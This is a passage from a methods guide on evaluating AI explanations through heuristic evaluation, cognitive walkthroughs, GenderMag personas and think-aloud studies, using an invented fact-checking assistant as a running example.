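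The test showed that practitioners could apply the guidelines to many kinds of product. It also exposed unclear wording. Participants confused the guideline on explanations with the one on capabilities eight times, and the team rephrased both. But the test did not establish that the reported violations caused users trouble. Participants could not see how the products worked internally, so they could notice a missing or vague explanation but were unlikely to notice a false one. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* now come with a library of examples and a workbook for deciding which guidelines to apply, which is useful because few products need all 18.

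Corbett, Saul and Pirrung, in *Interactive Machine Learning Heuristics*, wrote ten principles for systems that people train or correct as they use them. They extracted guidelines and known difficulties from the research literature, including two large reviews, and compared the results with Nielsen's list. One principle is to explain particular cases. For example, a system might explain that it classified a message as being about hockey because it has many more words related to hockey than to other sports. Another is to give users ways to judge the model's quality, such as its accuracy or confidence. Each principle has a note on what can go wrong, such as explanations that don't suit the user's level of understanding. The list would suit an assistant that learns from editors' corrections, but much of it concerns steering the model, which editors can't do if the system is fixed. When they published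 the list, Corbett and colleagues had used it to sort problems from their own user studies and planned to test it against Nielsen's.

In *A Means to what End?*, Deters, Droste and Schneider (2023) treat explanations as a means to goals such as transparency or user satisfaction, and group their heuristics by goal. Their interactive user study with a realistic software prototype suggested that matching heuristics to goals can make the assessment of explanations effective.

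This approach seems sound because the same feature can be a fault for one goal and a merit for another. An evaluator concerned with satisfaction might mark down an explanation that argues both sides because it is longer and less decisive. An evaluator concerned with catching errors might welcome it, since people in Palod and colleagues' exam study accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. Evaluators who haven't agreed on a goal could therefore justifiably rate the same explanation 0 and 3.

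The Explanation Scorecard is a scale rather than a list of faults. Klein and colleagues drafted it in 2020 during a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, revised it, with Klein among them. It ranks how far an explanation supports people who are trying to make sense of the system:

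| Level | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | The features the system looked at |
| 2 | Examples it got right |
| 3 | Examples it got wrong |
| 4 | The rules or reasoning behind its decisions |
| 5 | The reasons for its failures |
| 6 | Ways to explore how a changed input would change the answer |
| 7 | A two-way exchange in which the user corrects the system and both improve |

A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches. One text classifier explained its choice of the category "medicine" by highlighting "sickness" and "discomfort", and Hoffman and colleagues put it at level 1. A loan system that told applicants what income would have changed the decision reached level 6. The Eastmere sentence about the lease would probably count as level 1, because it only points to something in the input. If the developers added a few examples of claims the assistant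 had misjudged, the explanation would rise to level 3 and give editors information they could use.

To test the scale, three of the researchers scored 34 systems. The first two researchers agreed on only about half of them. Agreement reached 100% after three rounds of scoring and discussion, but the team revised the definitions along the way, so this doesn't show that a new team would agree. They left it to later studies to test whether higher-level explanations give people better mental models. The levels also measure how deep an explanation is, not whether it is true, so a rule that a model invented and presented as its reasoning could be scored at level 4, the same as an accurate explanation.

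More recent lists tend to repeat the same advice. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 papers that present an explanation interface along with design guidelines. The papers often recommend plain language, visible confidence and several levels of detail. Some, mostly on simpler and more transparent models, also recommend that an explanation faithfully represent how the model works. Others recommend that explanations resemble human reasoning, which may make them more plausible but less faithful when the model doesn't reason as people do.

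*Design Strategies for Explainable AI* (Sheridan, O'Sullivan and Murphy, 2024) presents 12 principles derived from two evaluations in which seven experts thought aloud while using IBM's explanation tools in a financial setting. The principles include showing which data the system used and making text and visuals reinforce each other. The researchers planned to validate the list with non-technical users but had not yet done so.

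*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) presents 11 heuristics, adapted from Nielsen's, for evaluating the features through which people comment on AI output. Items include whether users can find the entry point and whether the wording is clear. Staff at eBay applied the heuristics to 12 products, rating each item on a four-point scale with no middle option, so they had to decide whether the product did well or badly. Such a scale is useful for any list of heuristics, but these items have little bearing on whether an explanation is good.

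None of these lists was designed specifically for the written explanations and chains of thought that language models produce. Researchers have also written lists faster than they have tested them. Cappuccio and colleagues counted 53 controlled experiments on explanation interfaces and only two expert inspections. Mangold and colleagues found little validation or standardisation in how researchers evaluate explainable AI. A team testing a language model will therefore have to assemble its own list. For the fact-checking assistant, a reasonable list would combine the six principles in the first table, Amershi and colleagues' guideline on how well the system works, and the two additions about sources and contrary evidence.

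### A worked example

Three invented evaluators inspect the 24 outputs. Ines is a usability specialist, Marek checks facts for a newspaper and Joy builds language systems. On the Eastmere screen, the explanation repeats the claim and then gives the lease as the reason for calling it false. The 62% certainty is inside a closed panel, and the coloured words are labelled "attribution score". The evaluators make seven entries in total and merge them into four faults.

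| Fault | Principle | Found by | Outputs affected | Severity (Ines, Marek, Joy) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out evidence against the answer | Mention the strongest evidence against the answer | Marek | 7 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.3 |
| States the verdict flatly and hides the certainty in a closed panel | Visibility of system status | Ines, Joy | 24 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.7 |
| Labels the highlights "attribution score" | Match between system and the real world | Ines, Marek | 24 | 2, 1, 1 | 1.3 |
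| Repeats the claim before giving the reason | Aesthetic and minimalist design | Ines, Joy | 15 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 |

Joy filed the hidden certainty under error prevention and Ines filed it under system status, but opening the panel by default would resolve both entries. Marek rated the repetition 0 because editors often handle several claims at once and may like the reminder.

Only one evaluator found the worst fault, the missing evidence, so it would have come last if the team had ranked faults by how many people reported them. Joy rated it 2 because Evidence 2 is on the same screen and she expects editors to read it. Marek thinks that editors on a deadline will open the evidence only if the explanation gives them a reason to. The mean of 3.3 doesn't show this disagreement, so the report should also give the separate ratings. A think-aloud study would be a good way to test whether editors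 read the evidence when the explanation gives them no reason to.

All seven outputs with missing evidence were among the 12 wrong answers. The team chose half the sample because the answers were wrong, so 7 out of 24 is not an estimate of how often editors would see this fault in ordinary work. But it does suggest that the Eastmere omission was not an accident.

### What experts tend to miss

Marek's colleagues overlooked the missing evidence because the omission occurs in only seven of the 24 outputs, and only someone who reads the evidence would notice it. The label and the closed panel appear in every output and are visible at a glance. Layout faults like these can easily distract evaluators from faults in the content.

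Heuristic evaluation tends to find minor problems. Of the 249 problems in Nielsen's collection, 167 were minor. Speaking the user's language and keeping the design simple were among the five principles that explained the most minor problems, but neither was in the top ten for serious ones. Both are also among the easiest principles to apply to text. To counteract this, evaluators can go through the whole sample once for content, using the evidence and the key, before they look at presentation.

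Evaluators should also be willing to rate faults 0. UX Magazine's *what you really get from a heuristic evaluation* gives the example of a design that makes people remember something from one step to the next, which breaks a principle but may do no harm.

Experts may also overlook what would confuse readers because they know too much. Joy has seen thousands of attribution scores and has to make an effort to imagine an editor mistaking the score for the probability that the claim is true. Some of Amershi and colleagues' practitioners had similar trouble with the guidelines on social norms and bias. One thought a navigation app's information could not be biased, but another, evaluating the same kind of product, noticed that its walking times assumed a healthy user. Amershi and colleagues suggest a diverse group of evaluators may be necessary. At least one evaluator should have the same job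 as the readers and have had no part in building the system.

Evaluators may also overestimate how many editors would catch the omission, because it seems obvious once they know from the key that the Eastmere claim is true. They can reduce this bias if, before opening the key, they read each output and write down whether they would have accepted the answer.

The most dangerous failure is a false explanation that is written well enough to pass. Suppose that after the inspection, the developers instruct the assistant to mention all the evidence and state its certainty in the text. It now writes: "The claim is probably false (62% certain). Evidence 1 shows that the library renewed its lease in March 2025, and the closure reported in Evidence 2 was temporary." This is short and clear, uses an editor's vocabulary, deals with the evidence on both sides, and has none of the four faults in the table.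 But Evidence 2 contains nothing about the closure being temporary. An evaluator who compared the new text only with the list of faults would approve it, and the editor would have a reason to dismiss the one source that could have corrected the mistake. After any repair, the team should draw a new sample and check every statement in it against the evidence.

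## Running a cognitive walkthrough of explanations

Joy and Marek disagreed about whether an editor would read Evidence 2 without a prompt. A list of principles doesn't help them argue the point, because the answer depends on what the editor knows and wants at that moment. In a cognitive walkthrough, they have to say whether a particular kind of editor would read it at a particular step of the task, and write down why.

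### The classic procedure

Much of the work comes before the session, when the team describes the user, chooses the tasks and writes out the correct sequence of actions for each one. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Walkthrough* (2014) recommends a fuller description of the user than early guides gave. One guide's example was "Macintosh users who have worked with MacPaint", which could describe a practised illustrator or an 85-year-old sketching his flower beds. The tasks should be realistic, and the first should be easy so that the evaluators can learn the method on it.

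An action sequence lists what the user does and how the system responds. The chapter's example, for changing Chrome's search engine from Google to Bing, has 16 entries. The team has to decide how finely to divide the actions. Choosing Print from the File menu can count as one action, two or three.

The chapter describes sessions with three to eight people, such as usability specialists, writers, trainers and developers. A facilitator keeps the discussion on track, a notetaker records the results, and someone who knows the product answers questions about it. Designers may not defend their designs, and nobody redesigns anything during the session. Participants write any ideas for fixes on cards for later.

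At each step, the evaluators ask four questions, which come from a guide for practitioners that Wharton and three co-authors published in 1994:

1. Will the user be trying to achieve the right thing?
2. Will the user notice that the correct action is available?
3. Will the user connect that action with the result they want?
4. After the correct action, will the user see that they are making progress?

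The evaluators answer the questions by trying to tell a plausible story in which the user gets through the step. If they can, they move on. If they can't, they record a "no", the reason for it and what the user would have needed to know. In the Chrome example, an elderly person using the browser for the first time would probably fail at the menu icon, because they have no way of knowing that three horizontal bars stand for a menu. Spencer proposed a shorter version in 2000 with only two questions: will the user know what to do, and will they know afterwards that they did the right thing?

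Teams can run a cognitive walkthrough on sketches before they have a working product, but the method is slow. Researchers have begun to automate it, as in *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), where one language model plays the facilitator and another the evaluator.

Cognitive walkthroughs focus on first-time users, which limits their use for evaluating explanations. An editor who has seen the assistant give 200 good answers may read the next one less carefully than a newcomer would. The team can allow for this by describing a user who has worked with the assistant for a month.

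### Steps that take place in the reader's head

Every entry in the Chrome sequence is either a mouse action or something that appears on the screen. Reading an explanation also involves mental steps, such as noticing that the certainty is low or realising that two facts are compatible. If the team writes "reads the explanation" as a single step, evaluators will agree that the user can do it, and the walkthrough will reveal no problems. The team needs to list each inference separately, with the words on the screen that support it.

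The four questions still work for inferences if evaluators reword them slightly. Does the reader have any reason to wonder about this? Is the information they need in view? Will they connect it with the decision they are making? If they draw the wrong conclusion, will anything show them the mistake?

Spencer's shorter version is less suitable here because it covers both the user's goal and the action in a single question. If readers know how to open a source but don't want to, the problem needs a different fix than if they can't find the button.

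Another rule is that a success story may use only what the reader has seen by that step. Evaluators have already read the evidence, so without it they will tell stories in which the editor opens Evidence 2 because it contains the answer.

### The Eastmere claim in five steps

In this invented walkthrough, the user is an editor at a regional newspaper who has had the assistant for a month, checks about 30 claims a shift and knows nothing about Eastmere. Her task is to mark the claim true or false. The screen shows "False", then the explanation about the lease. The 62% certainty is in a closed panel. Below that are two headings, "Evidence 1" and "Evidence 2", which she has to click to read the text.

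| Step | Would she do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the answer and the reason for it | Yes | Both are at the top of the screen, in ordinary words |
| 2. Open the certainty panel and judge 62% to be low | No | The answer sounds definite, and she doesn't know what figure is normal |
| 3. Realise that a library can renew its lease in March and close later that year | No | A renewed lease suggests that the library stayed open, and she sees no later date to compare with March |
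| 4. Open Evidence 2 | No | She thinks she already has the answer |
| 5. Conclude that the library closed, and mark the claim true | Yes, if she gets this far | Evidence 2 reports the closure in October 2025 |

The fourth step shows why all four questions are worth asking. She will notice the heading, and when she clicks it, she will see immediately that the text matters. She might not connect the heading with checking the answer, since "Evidence 2" could just as well be a second source that supports it. But the main problem is with the first question. The explanation has already given her a reason, a source and a date, so she isn't looking for anything else, and a larger heading wouldn't change that.

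Either of the two preceding steps could have given her a reason to open Evidence 2. If she could see the certainty and knew that most answers come with 90% or more, she might check further. A more direct fix is to replace the heading "Evidence 2" with the source's headline, which presumably mentions the closure. The headline is safer than a summary by the assistant, which might describe the closure as temporary.

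In the classic procedure, evaluators follow only the correct path, so they would never record how easily an editor can read the explanation, click "False" and go on to the next claim. The team should also walk through those steps and ask at each one whether anything would make her stop.

The walkthrough should also include a claim that the assistant has judged correctly. If reading both pieces of evidence takes an extra minute per claim, a design that sent the editor to the evidence every time would add half an hour to her work over 30 claims, and she would probably learn to ignore it.

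### GenderMag and its personas

Some editors would open Evidence 2 out of habit. A team will pass the fourth step if it imagines a careful reader and fail it if it imagines a hasty one. GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a cognitive walkthrough that deals with this inconsistency by having evaluators play a persona, an invented user whose ways of solving problems are fixed in advance.

The personas differ in five styles: why they use technology, how confident they are with it, how they feel about risk, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they prefer to learn a process or to tinker. "Abi" uses technology only as far as a task requires, has less confidence than her peers, avoids risk, reads everything before acting and likes to learn step by step. "Tim" is the opposite in each style, and "Pat" has a mixture. Teams can change a persona's age, job, gender and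 background, but not the five styles. Abi's styles are more common among women and Tim's among men, which gives the method its name.

Guizani, Fallatah and colleagues (2022), in *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?*, give the three questions that evaluators ask. Would the persona have the intended subgoal at this step? Would they take the intended action? If they did, would they know that they had done the right thing and were getting closer to their goal? Evaluators give a reason for each answer. If the answer is no because of one of the persona's styles, they record an "inclusivity bug", a fault that affects people with that style more than others. Guizani and colleagues worked with an open-source software project, unrelated to AI explanations, whose team fixed such bugs, and newcomers then ran into 90% fewer of them.

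The choice of persona could change the result for the Eastmere claim. Abi might well open Evidence 2, because she likes to have all the information before she acts. Tim acts on the first relevant thing he finds, which is the lease. A team that used only Abi could conclude that editors will check the evidence, and miss readers like Tim, who are the most likely to be misled.

### Three AI teams try the method

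The main evidence on GenderMag and AI is a field study, *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025), in which three teams used GenderMag on their own products. Team Game was explaining the moves of an AI agent that played noughts and crosses on a board with nine columns and four rows, where a line of four wins. Team Weather had a dashboard that warned grape growers when cold might damage their vines. Team Farm was designing a dashboard for watering vineyards and was only starting to collect the data to train its model.

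All three teams chose Abi and adapted her to their users. For example, Team Farm's Abi was a 49-year-old farm manager who used he/him pronouns. Over eight sessions, the teams found 83 faults in the information from the AI and repaired 47 of them.

| Type of fault | Found | Repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to interpret the output | 27 | 14 | A chart of scores in two colours, with no key |
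| No apparent reason to look at it | 19 | 10 | Soil readings with no visible connection to watering |
| Unclear what to do next | 12 | 8 | A rectangle on a graph that users were meant to point at |
| Unclear how input and output are related | 9 | 7 | Scores that users couldn't match to squares on the board |
| Too little detail | 9 | 4 | A plot of land marked only "OK" |
| Unclear what has changed | 7 | 4 | A new move with no visible update for the other player |

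Most of these have counterparts in text. For example, the label "attribution score" is hard to interpret, and the heading "Evidence 2" gives an editor no apparent reason to look. The fixes were also familiar, such as keys, labels, extra detail and clearer icons.

The 83 faults are predictions about Abi, and the teams didn't check each of them with users. Team Game found 25 of them in one session, so the total depends heavily on how thoroughly one group worked. Researchers also helped the teams look for faults, so a team working alone might find fewer. They only watched while the teams chose repairs.

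In the first five sessions, no team considered that Abi might not believe the AI. Team Game noticed the gap when the researchers asked how the method should change. Its members said that when something goes wrong with ordinary software, either the user or the interface is at fault, but with AI, the AI itself may also be wrong. They suggested splitting the walkthrough into two branches, one in which the persona believes the output and one in which she doubts it.

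The researchers first put the split after the action, where evaluators ask whether the persona would know she had done the right thing. Team Farm found this confusing and went back to the original questions. Its members thought it made more sense to ask whether Abi understood the output before asking whether she believed it, but they worried about adding yet another question.

The researchers then moved the split to just before the action. Evaluators wrote down what Abi should do if she believed the AI's last output and what she should do if she didn't, and judged whether she would do it in each case. Team Game decided that a satisfied Abi would have no reason to review earlier moves, but a doubtful one would want to find out what had gone wrong. One member of Team Weather said, "The assumption is that you believe me." The team found that a grower who doubted its forecast had nothing to do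 next, because the dashboard offered no way to check it.

The new version yielded fewer faults per session than the original: 17 in two sessions (8.5 per session), compared with 54 in five (10.8 per session). Anderson and colleagues still call it more effective for AI products, mainly because teams considered doubt only when they used it, but this is to be expected because the new form told them to. A better argument for the new version is that it revealed a different kind of fault, including Team Weather's dead end, which no one had noticed when using the original questions. The counts can't show which version finds more faults, because there were so few sessions and the teams had already practised on their products.

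The split also leaves out the most dangerous case for the fact-checking assistant. It covers what the persona believes, but not whether the AI is right. An editor who doubts the Eastmere answer can open Evidence 2, so her branch works reasonably well. The editor who believes it is the one who makes the mistake. Evaluators should therefore combine the two and walk through four cases:

| | The editor believes the answer | The editor doubts the answer |
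|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Can she finish without needless checking? | Can she find something that confirms it? |
| The answer is wrong | Does anything give her a reason to doubt it? | Can she find out what the right answer is? |

### Did the repairs help users?

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) tested one team's repairs with users by comparing Team Game's original prototype with the repaired one. None of the 69 participants had taken a course in AI, and most were students at one university. In two-hour sessions, 34 used the original and 35 used the repaired version. They watched two AI agents play three games, predicted 17 of the blue agent's moves and wrote about its behaviour and flaws.

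Most of the repairs concerned the explanations. The two explanations that participants referred to most often were a display and a list. The display showed the exact probabilities of a win, a loss and a draw when users pointed at a score. The list, called "Top 5 Moves", showed the squares that the blue agent had rated highest for its last move.

To score mental models, the researchers looked for ten ideas in what participants wrote. They weighted each idea with the help of Team Game's lead, who had created the agents. Participants gained 15 points each time they noted that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 each time they wrote that the agent could learn. On average, they scored 129 with the repaired version and 109 with the original.

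The p-value for this difference was .049, just below the usual threshold of .05, and it came from a one-tailed test. Such a test looks for a difference in only one direction, and when the result goes that way, its p-value is half that of the ordinary two-tailed test, which would give about .098 here. Hamid and colleagues chose a one-tailed test because all the earlier studies they knew of had found that GenderMag improved users' experience. But harm was still possible, and they also found signs of it on another measure in this study. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to +44 points, so the repairs may have helped a great deal or not at all.

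The uncertainty may also be larger than the analysis suggests. The researchers assigned each of the 17 sessions to a version but analysed the 69 participants as independent, and people who attended together may have resembled one another. Repeated mentions counted, so people could also score higher by writing more. This is probably part of why the 27 people who mentioned either of the two prominent repairs averaged 144, while the eight who mentioned neither averaged 80.

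Still, the answers suggest that some people learned something. The odds that a person noted that the agent ignored its opponent were 4.6 times as high with the repaired version, even though nothing on the screen said so outright. The odds that a person noted that the agent picked high-scoring squares were about four times as high, but the new list came close to telling people that.

Predictions, however, seemed to get worse. The average error, calculated from the agent's own scores, rose from 0.113 to 0.126. This isn't significant at the usual level (p = .089), but the evidence is about as strong as the evidence for improved mental models would be on a two-tailed test, so anyone who accepts that improvement should also take the worse predictions seriously.

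The "Top 5 Moves" list probably explains both results. It showed people how the agent had chosen its last move, which helped them describe its behaviour. But some people also used it to predict the next move, even though the other player had since changed the board. At one point in the first game, the blue agent's next move was to square F3, which wasn't on the list. 20 of the 34 people with the original version predicted it, compared with 8 of the 35 who saw the list. The list did help at three other points.

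Hamid and colleagues suggest that people used the list as a shortcut when they needed to compare several moves. They also distinguish knowing facts about the agent from being able to simulate it, which takes practice. Similarly, a written explanation saying that the assistant relied on a lease could teach an editor something about that answer, but the editor may wrongly expect the assistant to treat the next lease the same way.

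They conclude that researchers should measure prediction only when users need to predict. In their example, someone buying a self-driving car may need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take. This is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if they had set prediction aside before seeing the results.

The gender gap in mental-model scores shrank as well. The women's median was 44 points below the men's with the original version and 24 points below with the repaired version, a reduction of 45%. Women scored significantly higher with the repairs than without them, again on a one-tailed test, while men's scores rose only slightly and not significantly. That difference in significance does not show that the gains differed, and Hamid and colleagues report no direct test of whether the gap had narrowed. The comparison included only 36 women and 28 men,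 divided between the two versions, so a few people could have moved the medians considerably.

The result fits the repairs, which the team had designed for Abi. Two-thirds of the women in the study and 43% of the men had mostly Abi-like styles. For this group, women and men together, the average score was 141 with the repaired version and 113 with the original.

Even if the benefit is real, the experiment can't show that GenderMag was responsible for it. A team that spent the same hours on a heuristic evaluation, or just on adding keys and exact figures, might have done as well. Testing that would require a third group of participants who used a version repaired by another method.

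### Walkthroughs of systems that work with text

The three teams' products were a board game and two farm dashboards. Their explanations consisted of charts, numbers and short labels, and nobody had to judge an argument written in sentences. Walkthroughs of systems that work with text are rarer, and most of the problems found in those below were in what surrounded the text.

Yildirim Erbasli (2022), in *Conversation-Based Assessments*, had 21 teams of students in a human-computer interaction course examine a chatbot that gives quizzes and comments on the answers. The teams used the four classic questions and reported that it wasn't clear whether to type an answer or click on one, how many questions there were, or how well they were doing. The uncertainty about typing or clicking pointed to a real defect, because the chatbot could misunderstand a typed answer to a true-or-false question.

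Yet none of the students who took the quizzes for their own course had this problem, as they all clicked. None of them clicked on the options of earlier questions either, which was another problem the teams had raised. The teams may still have been right that future students could do these things. A walkthrough identifies what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it will happen.

This chatbot's feedback was the closest thing it had to a written explanation. The teams counted the feedback as a sign that users would see their progress. One team suggested giving people more time to read it, or checking that they had understood it. When asked whether users would notice the correct action, the teams listed features such as blue buttons, large type and capital letters. The classic questions seem to have drawn their attention to the controls, which is a good reason to write the inferences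 into the sequence before the session.

Puglisi (2023), in *Developing Personas for Explainability Requirements by Means of a User Study*, created four personas (an overthinker, a critical thinker, a utilitarian and a minimalist) from a survey of 70 people, ten of whom also gave interviews. He then played each persona in a walkthrough of SEnti-Analyzer, a tool that classifies the sentiment of statements from software meetings. Three personas had trouble with statistics on the results page, such as "Kappa", and the fourth recognised the numbers only because he used similar ones at work. All four wanted help with the page. None asked why the tool had classified a particular sentence as negative, the question that an explanation of a text classifier would normally answer.

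Puglisi then watched one person from each group use the tool. He concluded that they resembled their personas, but the match was loose. When a file import failed, three of the four people immediately tried again, which none of the personas had done. The person matched with the minimalist, a persona who preferred short explanations, asked many questions and explored an extra feature. This is weak support for using the personas in place of users, because there was only one person per persona and the same researcher created the personas and judged the resemblance.

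Users can also take part in the walkthrough. *Retrospective End-User Walkthrough* (de Santana, Galeno and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for studying how people combine several AI models when they make a decision. Users work with the system first, then do the walkthrough as a debriefing. According to Anderson and colleagues, it revealed problems with trust, recency bias (giving too much weight to the latest information) and confirmation bias (favouring information that fits what one already believes).

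Confirmation bias could easily keep an editor from opening Evidence 2, and evaluators who already know the answer may find this hard to imagine. In a retrospective walkthrough, they could take a real editor back through the five steps and ask what she was thinking at each one. But Ericsson and Simon's warning about later explanations would apply to her account, especially if she never thought about Evidence 2.

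## Running a think-aloud study

The walkthrough team predicted that an editor who already had a reason, a source and a date would not open Evidence 2. In a think-aloud study, the team can watch real editors and hear what they are thinking as they decide whether to open it. The method is simple, but researchers can easily spoil the results with their questions, because asking an editor about the evidence may prompt her to read it.

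### The session

Participants should voice their thoughts without justifying them. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) write that people who simply voice their thoughts mostly speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. People who explain their thoughts to a listener have to put them in order, and they tend to choose more systematic strategies because those are easier to describe. Their performance often changes as a result, usually for the better. This is a problem for an evaluation because an editor who has to justify each verdict may check evidence that she would ignore at work.

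A suitable instruction would be: "Say whatever you are thinking while you decide about each claim. You don't need to explain it to me. Talk as if you were alone." In *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, a study of a computer tool that helps patients make decisions, researchers also told participants to act as if they were speaking to themselves.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) asked judges to narrate their thoughts while taking a survey, and also to mention anything that made no sense or that they would present differently. This suited the researchers' aim of improving the survey. But an editor who is looking for flaws in a screen will read it more closely than one who is trying to get through 30 claims, so it is better to save suggestions for the interview. The script for the judges is a good model for getting consent to record. The researchers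 explained why they wanted to record, who would see the recording and how they would anonymise quotations, and they started recording only if the judge agreed.

Participants need practice before the real items. Ericsson and Simon recommend simple warm-up tasks because many people, especially students, are used to explaining themselves. One such task is to multiply 24 by 36 in one's head. A participant who has understood the instruction will say steps in the calculation, such as "carry the 2" and "seven twenty", without explaining them.

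It also helps to practise on something like the real task. *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training*, a randomised trial with golfers, found no significant difference between the two kinds of training in how much people talked or what they talked about, but those who had practised on golf found the training clearer. For the fact-checking assistant, the practice item could be a claim on an unrelated subject. The editor should work through it herself, because if the researcher demonstrates and opens both pieces of evidence, the editor will learn that she is expected to do the same.

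After that, the researcher watches in silence and speaks only if the participant stops talking. *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk* recommends short prompts that give no direction, such as "keep on talking". The DCIDA researchers waited for ten seconds of silence and then asked people to reflect on their choices, which is a larger interruption. If an editor asks whether the lease settles the matter, the researcher can reply, "What would you do if I weren't here?"

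Silence is harder to interpret when the task is reading, because a quiet participant may just be reading. One who reads aloud is saying the words on the screen instead of her own thoughts. For *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening*, researchers put 66 small red dots in a leaflet, mostly after bullet points and short paragraphs, and asked people to comment whenever they reached one. They chose this technique because it had revealed more confusion and misreading in earlier work. A team could put dots at the end of the assistant's explanation and inside each evidence text, but not beside the headings, where a dot might encourage people to click. Dots also make people pause, so they are better for finding out how readers interpret an explanation than whether they would stop to check it.

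The recording should include the screen as well as the voice, with the time of every click and the final decision. An editor may say that she has checked the evidence when she has opened only one of the two texts.

The researcher interviews the editor after the last claim, when "why" questions can no longer affect any decision. The researcher can ask when the editor would rely on the assistant, what the certainty figure meant to her, and what she thought was in any evidence she didn't open. The researcher should reveal the correct answers only at the end, because an editor who learns that she was wrong about Eastmere will remember her doubts differently.

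### Talking during the task or over a recording

Participants can also work in silence and talk afterwards, usually while watching a recording of what they did. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined the results of 29 studies that compared the two procedures, some with several comparisons.

| Measure | Result | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the tasks | Longer when people talk during them, by 0.43 standard deviations | 9 |
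| Length of the whole session | Probably longer when people talk afterwards, by about 2 standard deviations | 6 |
| Usability problems found per participant | No clear difference | 14 |
| Share of comments that say what the person is doing | Probably higher during the task | 3 |
| Share of comments that explain something or describe a problem | Probably higher afterwards | 4 |

Where the table has "probably", the average difference was large but the studies disagreed so much that it could be due to chance. Sessions can take considerably longer when people talk after the task instead of during it. In a study of a healthcare system, they averaged 87 minutes instead of 50.

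People seem to remember fairly well what they looked at. In an eye-tracking study that Hertzum cites, 88% of the screen elements people later mentioned matched the record of their eye movements, and only 3% were things they had never looked at. But some people dislike watching recordings of themselves. In a small study with frail, elderly participants, the researchers stopped three of the five sessions with recordings because the participants found seeing their own mistakes stressful.

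The products in these studies were mostly websites, games, and office and healthcare systems, which were seldom meant to persuade anyone. When a study is about explanations, there is a further reason to have people talk during the task rather than afterward. If an editor who never thought about Evidence 2 watches the recording and sees the cursor pass its heading, she will probably feel she should have had a reason for ignoring it, and make one up.

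A team can combine the procedures by having editors talk while they work, then replaying two or three moments for them in the interview. The best opening question is "What were you thinking here?", and the researcher should accept "nothing" as an answer. Keeping these later comments separate in the analysis prevents anyone from mistaking them for thoughts the editor had while deciding.

### Choosing the items

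An hour is enough for about six claims and an interview, to judge by the sessions that Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe in *Show me the evidence*. With so few items, each one needs a purpose. This is a possible set for the fact-checking assistant:

| Item | Assistant's answer | Certainty | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True (right) | 94% | Agrees with the evidence |
| 2 | False (right) | 58% | Agrees with the evidence |
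| 3 | False (right) | 91% | Gives a figure that is not in the evidence |
| 4 | False (wrong) | 62% | Leaves out Evidence 2 (the Eastmere claim) |
| 5 | True (wrong) | 93% | Leaves out a later correction |
| 6 | True (wrong) | 60% | Cites a source that contradicts the answer |

Right and wrong answers both come with high and low certainty. If every wrong answer had low certainty, an editor could do well just by distrusting those answers, and the team would learn nothing about the explanations. "True" and "False" each appear three times for the same reason. The claims should be in a random order for each participant, so that the Eastmere claim doesn't always come when people are fresh or always when they are tired.

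The third item may be the most informative, because the answer is right but the explanation contradicts the evidence. An editor who accepts it without comment decides correctly, and her decision would appear as a success in a table of results. Only what she says and clicks can show that she never compared the figure with its source and would probably have missed the same fault in a wrong answer.

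A think-aloud study that leaves out the AI's wrong answers can still provide feedback on an explanation's format, but it cannot reveal overreliance. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) had people think aloud while using explanations from a system that recognises emotions in voices. The researchers selected only correct predictions because they weren't studying the effect of errors. The feedback on format included, for example, one participant who wanted the colours to appear on the text.

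### A pre-test that changed the study

Warren and colleagues used the think-aloud method to prepare a larger experiment on explanations in fact-checking. The experiment's results also form a chapter of Sun's thesis, and they include the weak correlation mentioned earlier between trust and the use of explanations.

The AI system was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model that anyone can download. It judged claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, a figure for its certainty and one of three texts. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict, and an uncertainty explanation gave reasons for the certainty figure, such as a conflict between two sources. The third text, included for comparison, only restated the verdict and the figure. Two evidence documents were available on the same screen.

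Five people aged 24 to 66 took part in the pre-test, with backgrounds in physics, international relations, computer science, translation and sustainability. Each spent about an hour judging six claims, two with each kind of text, in random order, and then gave an interview. The researchers recorded and transcribed the sessions.

At first, participants had to decide whether each claim was true or false. After three sessions, the researchers had noticed that people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. This was reasonable, because participants had the evidence in front of them and no time limit, and the question didn't require them to consider the AI.

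The researchers therefore changed the decision to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research". They asked participants to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims, and to decide whether they could rely on the AI or needed to investigate further. They also set a limit of five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared. In two more sessions, new participants paid more attention to the AI. Because both changes were made at once and the participants were different, it is impossible to tell which change was responsible.

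The sessions also exposed problems with the materials. Warren and colleagues replaced claims that were too vague, too familiar or too hard to understand. Participants often wanted to know where the evidence came from. The researchers didn't want opinions about particular publishers to influence the results, so they left out the publishers' names and added an instruction to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable.

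Five think-aloud sessions were enough to discover the main problem, which was that few people were using the explanations. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, because participants could have given sensible ratings to explanations they hadn't used in their decisions. An experiment with the original question might have shown no effect of the explanations because so few people were using them.

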